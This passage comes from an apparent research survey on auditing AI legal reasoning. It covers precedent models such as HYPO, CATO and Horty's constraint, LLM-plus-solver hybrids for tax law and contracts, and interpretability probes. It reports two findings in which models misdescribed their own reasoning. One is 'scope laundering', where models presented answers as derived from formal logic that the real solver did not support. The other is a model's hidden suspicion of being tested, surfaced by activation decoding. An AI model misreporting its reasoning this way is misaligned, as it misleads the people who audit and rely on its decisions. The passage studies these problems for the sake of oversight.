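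Other decisions depend more on the written reasoning. LegalReasoner was less accurate without its written steps, so those steps changed the result in at least some civil cases. Du and colleagues found that chains for hard mathematics problems almost always contained at least one step that shifted the answer, while chains for easy problems often contained none. If law follows the same pattern, the written reasoning is most likely to affect decisions about rare or easily confused charges and cases with several linked issues.

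Deciding a prison term is the legal task closest to the chemistry task. The court finds the range that applies to the amount taken, chooses a starting point, and adjusts it for a confession or compensation. A model that writes down each number can calculate the sentence from them, and a tester can change one number and work out what the new sentence should be. The MSR² fraud example lacks these numbers, so a tester could not do this with its trace.

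The hardest legal questions often depend on one judgement, such as whether a tug on a phone is force against the person. A model can make that judgement in a single step and then write a page supporting it, so a long explanation is not evidence that the model needed it to decide. A tester can check a case by asking for the charge many times with written reasoning and many times without. If the proportions of each charge are the same, the model did not need the written reasoning to reach its decision. If they differ, the reasoning affected the decision, and the tester can edit individual steps to see which findings were responsible.

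## Formal models of precedent and decisions computed by a program

Only experiments can show whether a language model's written reasoning produced its decision. An older kind of legal AI avoids this problem by showing the reader the steps that the program carried out. GLARE's syllogisms have the same form as those steps, but a language model writes all of them.

### HYPO's dimensions and CATO's factors

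The best-known programs of this kind deal with American trade secret law. In these cases, a company (the plaintiff) accuses someone, often a competitor or a former employee (the defendant), of misusing its confidential information. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented the first of these programs, HYPO, in 1987. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* describes the difficulty they faced in comparing cases, which can be legally similar even when their facts look very different. In one line of cases, courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as similar to a car, because all were dangerous without looking it. A search that ranks cases by similarity in meaning could easily miss such a link.

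HYPO compares cases on 13 dimensions. In principle, each dimension is a scale from most favourable to the plaintiff to most favourable to the defendant, but only three have positions in between. One is the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff disclosed the secret. Another has eight levels of security, from minimal measures to non-disclosure agreements with employees. The other ten dimensions only record whether something is true, such as whether the defendant signed a non-disclosure agreement.

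HYPO builds a three-step argument from a collection of 33 cases but does not pick a winner. In a dispute over rivets, the plaintiff cites *Space Aero v Darling*, an earlier case that the plaintiff won. The defendant can reply that the rivet maker disclosed its secrets to outsiders, unlike the plaintiff in *Space Aero*, and can cite two cases that defendants won. The plaintiff then tries to distinguish those two cases from its own.

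Vincent Aleven and Ashley developed CATO in the 1990s to teach law students how to distinguish cases. It replaces the dimensions with 26 factors. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that is either present or absent and always favours the same side. For example, "The defendant obtained the information by deception" favours the plaintiff. A person reads each of CATO's 148 cases and lists its factors, and the program works only from these lists.

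### When a precedent forces a result

The philosopher John Horty used factors to define when a precedent leaves a later court no choice. The idea behind his approach, according to *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, is that a court must decide consistently with the way earlier courts weighed the reasons on each side. In the simpler version, called the result model, a precedent binds a later case that is at least as strong for the side that won. Let *P*(*X*) be the factors in case *X* that favour the plaintiff and *D*(*X*) those that favour the defendant. If the plaintiff won precedent *X*, the plaintiff must also win a new case *Y* whenever

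*P*(*X*) ⊆ *P*(*Y*) and *D*(*Y*) ⊆ *D*(*X*)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The new case must contain every factor that helped the plaintiff in the precedent and no factor for the defendant that the precedent lacked. The invented cases below use five of CATO's factors.

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
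| Precedent | Deception, security measures | Disclosed to outsiders | Plaintiff won |
| Case A | Deception, security measures, bribed employee | Disclosed to outsiders | Plaintiff must win |
| Case B | Deception, security measures | Disclosed to outsiders, reverse-engineerable | Open |
| Case C | Deception | Disclosed to outsiders | Open in the result model |

For Case A, the comparison is

{deception, security measures} ⊆ {deception, security measures, bribed employee}

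{disclosed to outsiders} ⊆ {disclosed to outsiders}

Both lines are true, so the precedent forces a decision for the plaintiff. For Case B, the second line becomes

{disclosed to outsiders, reverse-engineerable} ⊆ {disclosed to outsiders}

In Case B, a competitor could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart, which was not possible in the precedent. The defendant can distinguish the precedent on this ground, although the court may still decide for the plaintiff.

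Case C is open because the plaintiff took no security measures. But suppose the court in the precedent had ruled that deception alone outweighed the disclosure. Horty's second version, the reason model, replaces *P*(*X*) with the factors that the court relied on, here {deception}. Both conditions then hold for Case C, and the plaintiff must win. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as the special case in which the court relied on every factor in the winner's favour. The reason plays a similar role to the *ratio decidendi*, which GLARE's precedents lack.

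The reason model also limits the reasons a court may give. If the court in Case B decides for the defendant, it cannot give the disclosure to outsiders as its only reason, because the precedent established that deception and security measures together outweigh disclosure. The court has to rely at least partly on reverse engineering. A program can therefore reject a draft judgment whose stated reason conflicts with precedent, even if the outcome is allowed.

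### What the calculation guarantees

All four questions about a source have definite answers in such a calculation. The program names the precedent it used, and anyone can compare the factor sets to confirm that the precedent supports the result. Dependence is also easy to establish, because if a second precedent forces the result in Case A, the program can list both. In removal tests on language models, redundant authorities hide each other's influence. The derivation is complete because nothing outside the factor sets and the stored cases can affect it.

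A defendant in Case A can also work out which objections would help. Disproving the deception, or showing that the product could be reverse-engineered, would free the court to decide either way. Disproving the bribery would change nothing, because the precedent did not depend on it.

Horty's definition also fixes the direction of the comparison, so a program that applied it could not treat the refusal of a weak claim as a reason to refuse a stronger one. DeepSeek made this mistake in the refund experiment of Yao and colleagues.

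A program with these guarantees often has no answer. In Case B, for example, no precedent forces a result, so a system that must output a decision needs a further rule. Precedents can also conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one court decided for the plaintiff and another decided for the defendant on facts that favoured the plaintiff more. A third case can then be at least as strong for the plaintiff as the first precedent and at least as strong for the defendant as the second, so the model requires opposite results. Factors alone cannot resolve this conflict, and a lawyer would ask which court was higher and which decision came later.

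Experts also disagree about the right formal model. Bench-Capon and Atkinson argue in *Precedential Constraint* that comparing whole cases ignores the separate issues that lawyers divide them into. In trade secret law, whether the information was a secret is one issue and whether the defendant took it improperly is another. Under the definition above, a new factor on either issue lets a court depart from the precedent on both.

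Another dispute concerns CATO's hierarchy, which groups factors under broader concerns, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret. In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon reports a proof by Canavotto and Horty that adding these concerns to the model removes the constraint on some cases and imposes it on others that the basic factors leave free. Bench-Capon concludes that the concerns should help to explain a decision but not constrain it. Lawyers might find an explanation based on these concerns easier to follow, but it would no longer be a record of the calculation.

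### Choosing the factors

Someone must decide which factors the facts contain. CATO has one factor for information that a competitor could reverse-engineer and another for information that the defendant did reverse-engineer. Testimony that the product is simple may establish the first but not the second. If the analyst records the wrong factor, the program may reach the wrong result even though it compares the sets of factors correctly.

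Choosing which factors to list is also a judgement. CATO has factors for deception and invasive techniques that have no counterpart among HYPO's dimensions, and Bench-Capon notes that analysing more cases brings new factors to light. Until somebody adds a factor, the facts it would describe cannot affect any result. The derivation fully records what the program did, but it may leave out something that a court would consider important.

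Factors also don't record differences of degree. In Bench-Capon's mapping, CATO's factor for disclosure to outsiders covers every point on HYPO's scale except zero disclosures. A plaintiff who told one supplier therefore gets the same factor as one who told a thousand, and only another factor could distinguish them. The factor for security measures covers seven of the eight levels. In the phone case, a factor called "force against the person" would apply equally to bending back a finger and pushing someone against a wall, and the analyst would have to decide whether a tug on a phone counts.

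Later models reintroduce dimensions, so a precedent binds only if the new case is at least as strong on every dimension for the side that won the earlier case. This accounts for differences of degree, but it makes precedents easy to avoid. If a plaintiff won after disclosing a secret to 20 people, a later plaintiff who told 21 could not rely on that case unless the earlier court had stated a higher limit.

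Some dimensions cannot be divided into factors, because which side a value favours depends on another dimension. Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, discuss whether a person who moved abroad has changed tax domicile. The relevant dimensions include the length of the absence and the share of income from the foreign country. The same small share may be a reason to find no change after a short absence but sufficient for a change after a long one.

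### Language models as users of factors

An obvious design has a language model read the facts and a program compare the factor sets, since each does that task well. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, show why the program should do the comparison. They gave six model configurations pairs of invented trade secret cases, already reduced to four factors each, and asked them to reason in the manner of CATO. A program applied the formal rules to produce the correct answers.

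The easiest task was to list the distinctions, which are the factors that make the precedent a poor guide to the new case. The next task was to judge how much a distinction matters. If the new plaintiff took no security measures, the defendant can emphasise this, but the plaintiff can downplay it by pointing to a non-disclosure agreement, which was also a step to protect the information. A distinction is significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it. The hardest task was to find every significant distinction between two cases.

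| Model | Lists distinctions correctly (%) | Judges one distinction correctly (%) | Finds exactly the significant ones (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92.1 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 85.8 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 100 | 78.7 | 34.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 77.1 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 64.8 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 100 | 30.0 | 0.0 |

An answer to the last task counts only if the whole set of distinctions is right, so a small error rate per distinction compounds. But two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions, and independent errors at GPT-5's rate would still leave about 52% of the sets correct (0.921⁸). Keeping track of the whole comparison was evidently harder for the models than judging a single point, although the test cases for the last task may also have been harder.

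Zhang and colleagues found that most of the models wrote more reasoning when they were wrong than when they were right. GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens (word fragments) on wrong answers to the second task and 3,081 on correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but a short program already applies such rules without error.

The rules still need checking. In the paper's worked example, a distinction can be downplayed if the current case contains a substitute for the factor. In the prompt given to the models, the substitute must be in the other case. The two definitions give the same result for the worked example but can differ elsewhere. Readers can spot this discrepancy in the written definitions, but it would be much harder to find if the rule existed only in a model's behavior.

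Language models are better suited to reading the facts, though the evidence on how well they do it is limited. To get labelled text for a study of models' internal states, Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, had models write short passages that each expressed one of CATO's factors, and kept only those in which the models' labels confirmed the factor. A human check of 220 passages agreed with the labels 98.6% of the time. Real judgments run to many pages, mix several factors and report contested evidence, so accuracy on them could be much lower.

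### Translating facts into logic in tax law

In other hybrids, the language model translates text into formal logic and a solver program derives the answer. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on American tax law. People had already written the statutes as rules in Prolog, a programming language for logic. The model only had to turn each taxpayer's story into Prolog facts, such as who was married to whom and what each person earned. The solver then calculated the tax.

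They compared this with giving the same models the statutes and asking for the answer directly. They also changed the numbers in the statutes and the stories and reran the test. The table shows how often the tax was exactly right.

| Model | Direct answer, original (%) | Solver, original (%) | Direct answer, changed (%) | Solver, changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 82 | 15 | 80 |
| o4-mini | 59 | 85 | 43 | 70 |
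| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 | 83 | 54 | 84 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82 | 83 | 66 | 77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81 | 88 | 73 | 81 |

Changing a statute while keeping the facts fixed is a counterfactual test of whether a decision depends on that statute. A solver must use the new rule because its program contains no other, but a model that answers directly may apply the statute it learned in training. When only the rules changed, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 82% to 77% when it answered directly and from 83% to 79% with the solver, so this change alone affected both methods about equally for that model. The gap between the methods is wider when the stories change as well.

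The models may have memorised some of the test questions, which could explain part of the direct results. Kordjamshidi and colleagues asked models to pick the original wording of a test case from among close paraphrases. After correction for chance, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o about 25%. Models that picked the original wording more often also tended to answer more questions correctly. But these models are also mostly newer and more capable, so the correlation does not prove that memorisation was the cause.

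The comparison slightly favours the solver because the reference answers for the changed questions come from running the same altered Prolog rules that the hybrid uses. If the wording of a statute did not match its altered rule, the mistake would count only against the direct answers. Kordjamshidi and colleagues checked the new rules by hand to prevent this.

The hybrid did worse on questions about legal concepts rather than arithmetic, such as whether one person is another's dependant. Gemini 3 Pro answered 92% of these correctly on its own and 80% through the solver. The solver applies the rules correctly, so the drop probably arises when the model translates the story into facts or the question into a query. Choosing a criminal charge is more like answering these questions than calculating a tax bill.

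A solver can also return no answer when the translation fails its checks. Kordjamshidi and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Jurayj and colleagues that tested GPT-5 on tax calculations. When GPT-5 answered directly, it was right in 76% of cases and wrong in 24%. With a solver and hand-written statutes, it was right in 50%, wrong in 2%, and gave no answer in the rest. A court might prefer the system with the solver if a person decides the cases it leaves unanswered.

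### Translating contracts, and pretending to run the solver

Tax statutes are unusually precise, and in that test people had formalised them in advance. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, gave language models the harder job of formalising the legal text themselves. The models received a clause *P* from a real non-disclosure agreement and a statement *H* about it, and had to say whether *P* implied *H* (*P* and not-*H* cannot both be true), contradicted it (*P* and *H* cannot both be true) or was neutral (neither applies).

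This standard is stricter than ordinary legal reading. One clause allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". A lawyer might conclude that this means only the purposes stated in the agreement. That does not strictly follow, because the clause does not state that the agreement names the purpose. Wang and colleagues relabelled an existing dataset by the strict standard, which changed the labels of 71 statements from implied to neutral.

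The study compared three methods. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it translated the text into logic and then worked out what a solver would conclude, without running one. In the third, the solver Z3 processed the translation.

| Model | Direct answer (%) | Model imitates the solver (%) | Real solver (%) | Translations that never ran properly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
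| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models perform best when they imitate the solver, but DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did better when they answered directly. The published solver error rates for Claude also conflict. The errors listed by type add up to 12%, but the accuracy in the table implies 25.5%. If the lower figure is right, Claude, the most accurate model in the test, did better with the real solver than by imitating it.

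When imitating the solver, the models often presented a firm answer as the result of formal logic, although the real solver returned "neutral" for the same translation. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. It occurred in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding invalid translations lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%. Many of these answers may have been correct, but they did not follow from the formal translation. A reader can detect the problem only if an outside program logs whether the solver ran and what it returned, as with any other module call.

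Running the real solver guarantees that the answer follows from the translation, but not that the translation matches the contract. For a clause about returning materials on request, one model added rules about permissions and about duties that survive the end of the agreement, none of which were in the clause. The prompt partly invited such additions by telling the models to write down the assumptions a legal reader would make. A valid proof looks the same whether the rule behind it is real or invented, and a reader who trusts the solver may not check the premises.

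### The phone case in a hybrid system

Suppose a system treats its past cases as binding and uses two factors. "Force against the person" favours robbery, and "sudden grab at the object" favours snatching. A person has recorded both factors for the fingers case, decided as robbery, and only the grab for the handbag case, decided as snatching. A language model reads the new file and lists the factors present in it, and a program then applies the result model.

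If the model lists only the grab, the handbag case requires a charge of snatching. If it also lists force against the person, the fingers case requires a charge of robbery. The program makes no error either way, and the charge depends entirely on whether the model treated a tug on a phone as force against the person.

The man's earlier sentence for robbery is not a factor, so the program can't use it in its calculation, but it can still influence the language model, which reads the whole file. If the record leads the model to list force against the person, the program will output robbery, cite the fingers case and print an error-free derivation. The unexplained influence from the second trace remains, but it now affects the translation instead of the final choice of charge.

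This helps an auditor, who can test a single yes-or-no entry instead of a page of prose. The auditor can delete the line about the record and rerun only the factor extraction to see whether the entry changes. A safer design would remove the record before the model reads the file. The fixed rule also solves the problem that Somov and colleagues found with checklists, because a correction to an entry always carries through to the charge.

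Wang and colleagues also propose using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would turn a neutral result into a definite one. For the phone case, it might find that robbery follows only if pulling an object out of a closed hand counts as violence against the person. A judge could then decide that question openly. Judges may well disagree about it, as Wang and colleagues' two annotators did on 19% of their examples, mostly about whether a conclusion needed an unstated assumption. But the defendant would know which assumption to contest on appeal.

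## Evidence from inside the model

In the hybrid version of the phone case, the program's calculation can be inspected, but the language model's judgement on whether a tug is force against the person remains hidden. Researchers who have a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can record and alter what happens inside the model as it processes the file.

For every word fragment, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. These include the hidden states that Sadhu and colleagues decoded sentence by sentence. A single number rarely means anything on its own, so researchers need tools to interpret the whole list.

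### Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching

A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to read one piece of information from the activations. To build a probe for force against the person, a researcher runs the model on passages with and without such force and fits the numbers *w* and *b* in

P(force is present) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations and σ converts the result into a probability. The model itself does not change. If the probe sorts new passages correctly, the activations contain information that separates the two groups. That information could be the legal concept, or just a word like "punched" that is more common in one group. The probe also cannot show whether the model does anything with it.

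A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the model's activations into parts that a person may be able to label. It is trained to rebuild each list of activations from a few items in a large dictionary of learned features. One published dictionary for the small model Qwen3-8B has 65,536 features and uses 100 of them for each word fragment. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. A sparse autoencoder can show that a few features hold most of the readable information about a concept, but like a probe, it cannot show that the model uses those features.

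Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect a model's decision. The researcher runs the model on two files that differ in one respect, such as one that describes a tug and one that describes bent fingers, then copies selected activations from the second run into the first. If the charge changes from snatching to robbery, the copied activations can affect the charge. If it stays the same, another part of the model may have supplied the same information.

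### A signal the model contains and a signal it uses

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) distinguishes four claims about a feature. Association means the feature tracks a concept. Control means changing the feature changes the output. Sufficiency means the feature's values on ordinary inputs are enough to produce the output. Use means the model's own computation depends on the feature.

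They test the last two claims by exchanging a feature's value between matched inputs. For the phone case, the measures would be

Installation = (robbery rate for the tug file with the other file's value − normal rate for the tug file) / *D*

Removal = (normal robbery rate for the fingers file − rate for that file with the tug file's value) / *D*

where *D* is the normal difference in robbery rates between the two files. Suppose the model outputs robbery in 10% of runs on the tug file and 90% on the fingers file. If installing the "force" value raises the first rate to 70%, installation is 60/80, or 0.75. If removing it lowers the second rate only to 80%, removal is 10/80, or 0.125. The feature would then be largely sufficient for a robbery charge, but the model would usually reach that charge without it.

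Che and Li applied these tests to a published feature in Gemma 2 2B that is more active when a question names something the model does not know. Earlier researchers had found that boosting this feature makes the model decline to answer. Che and Li reproduced the effect, raising the share of declined questions from 33.0% to 79.0%, but the boost pushed the feature far beyond any value they observed on ordinary questions. On a new set of questions, setting the feature near the top of its natural range changed the rate by only 1.5 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Their exchange tests gave similar results.

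| Feature or set of features | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown names, Gemma 2 2B (one published feature) | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known versus unknown names, Llama 3.1 8B (direction fitted to the activations) | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Singular or plural verbs, Pythia-70M (147 published features) | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The verb features show that the tests can detect a signal that a model uses. The Llama result is harder to interpret. Later parts of a model can compensate for an edit, so a low removal score is weak evidence that the model does not use a signal.

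Information may also take effect in one part of a model before it becomes readable in another. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), which examined 41 models that grade other models' answers, editing activations changed the verdict at earlier layers than those where the verdict first became readable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used probes to predict when a grader's verdict would change with the order of the answers, and concluded that the results show "predictive signal but not causal use".

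### What triggers a citation marker

Wallat and colleagues' planting probe showed that a few copied words can move a citation, but not how the model generates the citation marker. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) used activation patching to study this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

In the experiment, the model received a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of Uganda is. Its instructions were to add a citation marker if the document contained relevant information, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without one. The model answered each question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same structure.

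After the answer, the model could write either an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss measured its preference as the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the bracket minus its score for the full stop. The effect of a patch is then

Score = (patched difference − irrelevant-document difference) / (relevant-document difference − irrelevant-document difference)

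Activations from the relevant run were copied into the irrelevant one. A score of 1 meant that this patch fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 meant that it had no effect.

Van Dort and Heuss found that the model matches names in the document with names in the question. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and this information passes to the same word in the question. Although the question is worded identically in both runs, swapping the activations at that one word could restore or break the citation. Many later components also contribute. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the citation behavior, while restoring a single component typically recovered only 10% to 30%. They infer that several conditions must all hold before the model cites.

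Strengthening or weakening these components corrected many of the citation mistakes. Multiplying the output of some by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations. Multiplying the output of others by 0.6 suppressed 9 of 13 spurious citations, with a small loss of correct answers. With only 13 cases, the true success rate could range from about 39% to 91%. Across the full dataset, strengthening the components produced more correct citations but also slightly more spurious ones. The components therefore seem to affect how readily the model cites in general, and adjusting them does not make it check whether it used the document.

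The results were weak on questions that needed several documents, which are closer to a legal case with several precedents. On 6,808 such questions, the share of answers that cited exactly the required documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, and the number with both a correct answer and correct citations from 4 to 124. The repair clearly did not solve the problem, although Van Dort and Heuss may have missed some correct citations in other formats, such as "from Document 1".

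Van Dort and Heuss also infer that the model can produce citations through a separate process that runs alongside answering, mainly because the activations at the answer word were not among the most decisive for the citation. This would explain why planted words can change a citation without changing the answer, as in Khan and Bhuyan's Heath Ledger example. But van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they cannot tell how far the two processes overlap. They also report a cluster of patching effects at the final answer words, which fits less well with separate processes.

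The experiment also cannot distinguish matching names from judging relevance, because the relevant document both named the country and answered the question, while the irrelevant one did neither. If the model still cited a sentence about Uganda's coffee exports for "Kampala", that would show that a matching name is enough to trigger a citation. A document that gave the wrong capital would help to show whether the answer came from the document or from training. Until someone runs such tests, separate processes are a plausible account of this one model, and the experiment does not establish that any particular citation was unfaithful.

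### Signals for all 26 legal factors

Zhang and Ashley looked in three small open models for signals of CATO's factors, the typical fact patterns that favour one side in a trade secret dispute. They ran short passages through the models and trained a probe for each factor at three layers. They report results as AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random passage containing the factor above a random passage without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

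Probes that used all the activations scored between 0.998 and 1.000 for every factor in every model at the best of the three layers. Zhang and Ashley then used sparse autoencoders to see how well a few features could detect the factors. The scores below are averages over the 26 factors at the middle layer.

| What the classifier could use | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random features | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
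| One selected feature | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Five selected features | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

At the best layer for each factor, single features scored between 0.86 and 1.00.

As a control, Zhang and Ashley trained a classifier on the words and word pairs in each passage instead of the model's activations. It was also nearly perfect. Their published examples for the factor "no security measures" show why. Two of the four passages contain the same sentence about keeping specifications "on a shared drive with no access controls", although one concerns a biotech firm and the other a chemicals formula. A probe could score well by detecting such phrases, so the near-perfect scores do not show whether the model represents the legal factor or only registers the usual vocabulary.

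One result suggests that some features track a topic more than a legal distinction. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature is the best signal for both of CATO's reverse-engineering factors, one for whether a competitor could reverse-engineer the information and the other for whether the defendant did.

The experiment cannot show that factors drive a decision because the models did not decide any cases. They only read the passages. Zhang and Ashley propose suppressing or amplifying a selected feature to see whether a model's output depends on it. Che and Li's results suggest a more demanding version of this test:

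1. Write pairs of full case files that differ in one factor, such as whether the defendant signed a non-disclosure agreement. Vary the wording between pairs, and include decoys that use the factor's vocabulary without its legal meaning, such as an agreement signed by an unrelated company.
2. Have the model decide every file many times, and record how often the plaintiff wins.
3. Exchange the feature's value between the files in each pair, using only values that the model produced on these files, and calculate installation and removal.
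4. Repeat the exchange with random features, and check that the edit leaves the model's reading of other factors unchanged.

If exchanging the real feature moves the decision towards the other file's and exchanging random features does not, the decision depends on the real feature. If that feature also does not respond to the decoys, it is probably close to the legal factor. An auditor could test completeness the same way, by looking for a feature that represents the man's criminal record in the phone case and exchanging it between files with and without the record.

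### Shifting judgments of blame

The closest experiment concerns moral blame, not law. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five small open models represent intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, control over the outcome, and obligation. Criminal courts weigh similar questions. In one scenario, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings. A platoon leader knows that workers are cleaning one of them and chooses that building. The model must rate each person's blame as none, low, medium or high.

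Probes for intention and obligation reached almost 90% accuracy in the three larger models, compared with 50% for guessing. For the controlled scenarios, each probe was tested on a type of scenario absent from its training data. In these models, the probes also beat a word-count classifier at most layers, so the objection about vocabulary applies less to these results than to Zhang and Ashley's.

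Yu and colleagues then shifted the activations along each probe's direction just before the model wrote its rating. They tested 50 combinations of model, task and dimension. A combination passed if an upward shift raised blame and a downward shift lowered it in significantly more than half the questions. The effect also had to exceed that of a random shift and that of a shift along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Sixty percent of the way through the layers, 33 combinations passed, compared with 9 at the final layer. Intention and obligation passed in all five models.

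This is good evidence that these directions can control a judgment of blame, but weaker evidence that the models normally use them, because the researchers chose the size of the shift instead of copying a value from another scenario. Swapping values between two versions of the artillery case, one in which the platoon leader knows about the workers and one in which nobody does, would directly test whether the models normally use these directions.

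### Legal exams and larger models

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) altered models while they answered multiple-choice questions on Chinese, American and Swiss law. The researchers estimated how much each neuron, a single unit inside the model, contributed to the correct answers, and switched off the 0.5% that contributed most. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on CaseHOLD, the American test, fell from 67.8% to 0.2%.

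That fall in accuracy is too large to represent a loss of legal knowledge, since guessing among the five options would score about 20%. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Switching off random neurons, which was meant to leave accuracy unchanged, raised it in 13 of the 21 combinations of model and legal test, in one case from 14.2% to 43.6%. The original scores may therefore partly reflect problems with answer format. Onami and colleagues also found neurons whose removal mainly affected the task used to identify them, but the experiment cannot show what legal concept, if any, those neurons represent.

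Work on larger models shows more clearly what a trace of internal steps might look like. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, it answered Sacramento. The model therefore used the intermediate step, although it also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. A comparable legal test would replace the features for "force against the object" with those for "force against the person" and check whether the model then classified a snatching as robbery. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ in either a fact or the definition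 of a rule. The same design could separate the effects of the two when a model applies a statute.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how early the final answer can be read in two much larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. It compared a probe on the model's activations with a second language model that read only the written reasoning. On easier questions that mostly test recall, the probe could identify the final answer long before the second model could. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident cut the generated text by up to 80%, with similar accuracy. On hard science questions the reduction was 30%, and in DeepSeek-R1 the answer became readable in the text at about the same rate as in the activations. This contrast is another reason to expect written reasoning to matter less for routine charges than for difficult ones.

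Ordinary linear probes failed at this task. Boppana and colleagues succeeded only with a probe that combines activations from many positions in the text. If a simple probe finds no trace of a criminal record, an auditor therefore cannot conclude that the model did not use the record.

### Obstacles to auditing a real decision

All these methods need access to the model's internals. Anthropic's researchers can examine Claude, but a defendant whose case went through a closed commercial model could not repeat the work, and the court could do so only if the developer cooperated. An open model removes this obstacle, but most of the experiments closest to law used models with at most 8 billion parameters. A signal's location in one model also does not carry over to another, because each has its own activations and feature dictionary.

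Another problem is that the texts were short. Zhang and Ashley used passages of two to four sentences, and van Dort and Heuss used single-sentence documents. A real case file may contain conflicting accounts, such as a victim saying that a man twisted her wrist and the man denying that he touched her. A probe for force might respond to the allegation, the denial or the court's finding, although only the finding should count.

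Computing time also limits what an auditor can do. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that a thorough patching method took about five hours to trace one short query through GPT-2 Large, a very small model by current standards. Faster methods took less than ten seconds, but they estimate each connection's effect instead of testing it. Even with enough computing power, a trace may not be informative. Lindsey and colleagues found their traces satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

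A judge or litigant would also struggle to understand the results. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the outputs of its earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an alternative. One copy of a model turns an activation into ordinary text, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. In Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed apparent suspicions of being tested that did not appear in the model's output. In a legal AI system, it might draw an auditor's attention to a criminal record that the output did not mention and suggest a counterfactual test that nobody had thought to run.

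But these descriptions can include false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king the passage never mentions, and for the phone case, it might mention a knife that is not in the file. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited a description to change the rhyme the model was planning, and the edit worked only about half the time. A judge could easily read such a description but would need other evidence to know whether it was true.

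## Use in courts and arbitration, and what the law requires

Courts and arbitrators already use language models to draft decisions in live disputes. Institutions that officially use them this way leave the final decision to a person. How much that person can find out about a draft depends on the records the system keeps and shows.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a provider of private dispute resolution, announced its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025 in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*. The AI arbitrator handles two-party construction disputes that rely only on documents, and both parties must agree to use it. According to the National Law Review, claims can be worth up to $25,000.

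The American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes the procedure for arbitration with its AI system. The parties submit their claims and evidence and confirm that the system has summarised them correctly. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) adds that the arbitrator sees the summaries and the parties' comments on them before confirming the structure of the award. The platform also highlights timelines and flags missing submissions, according to the AAA's January 2026 update, *AI Arbitrator*.

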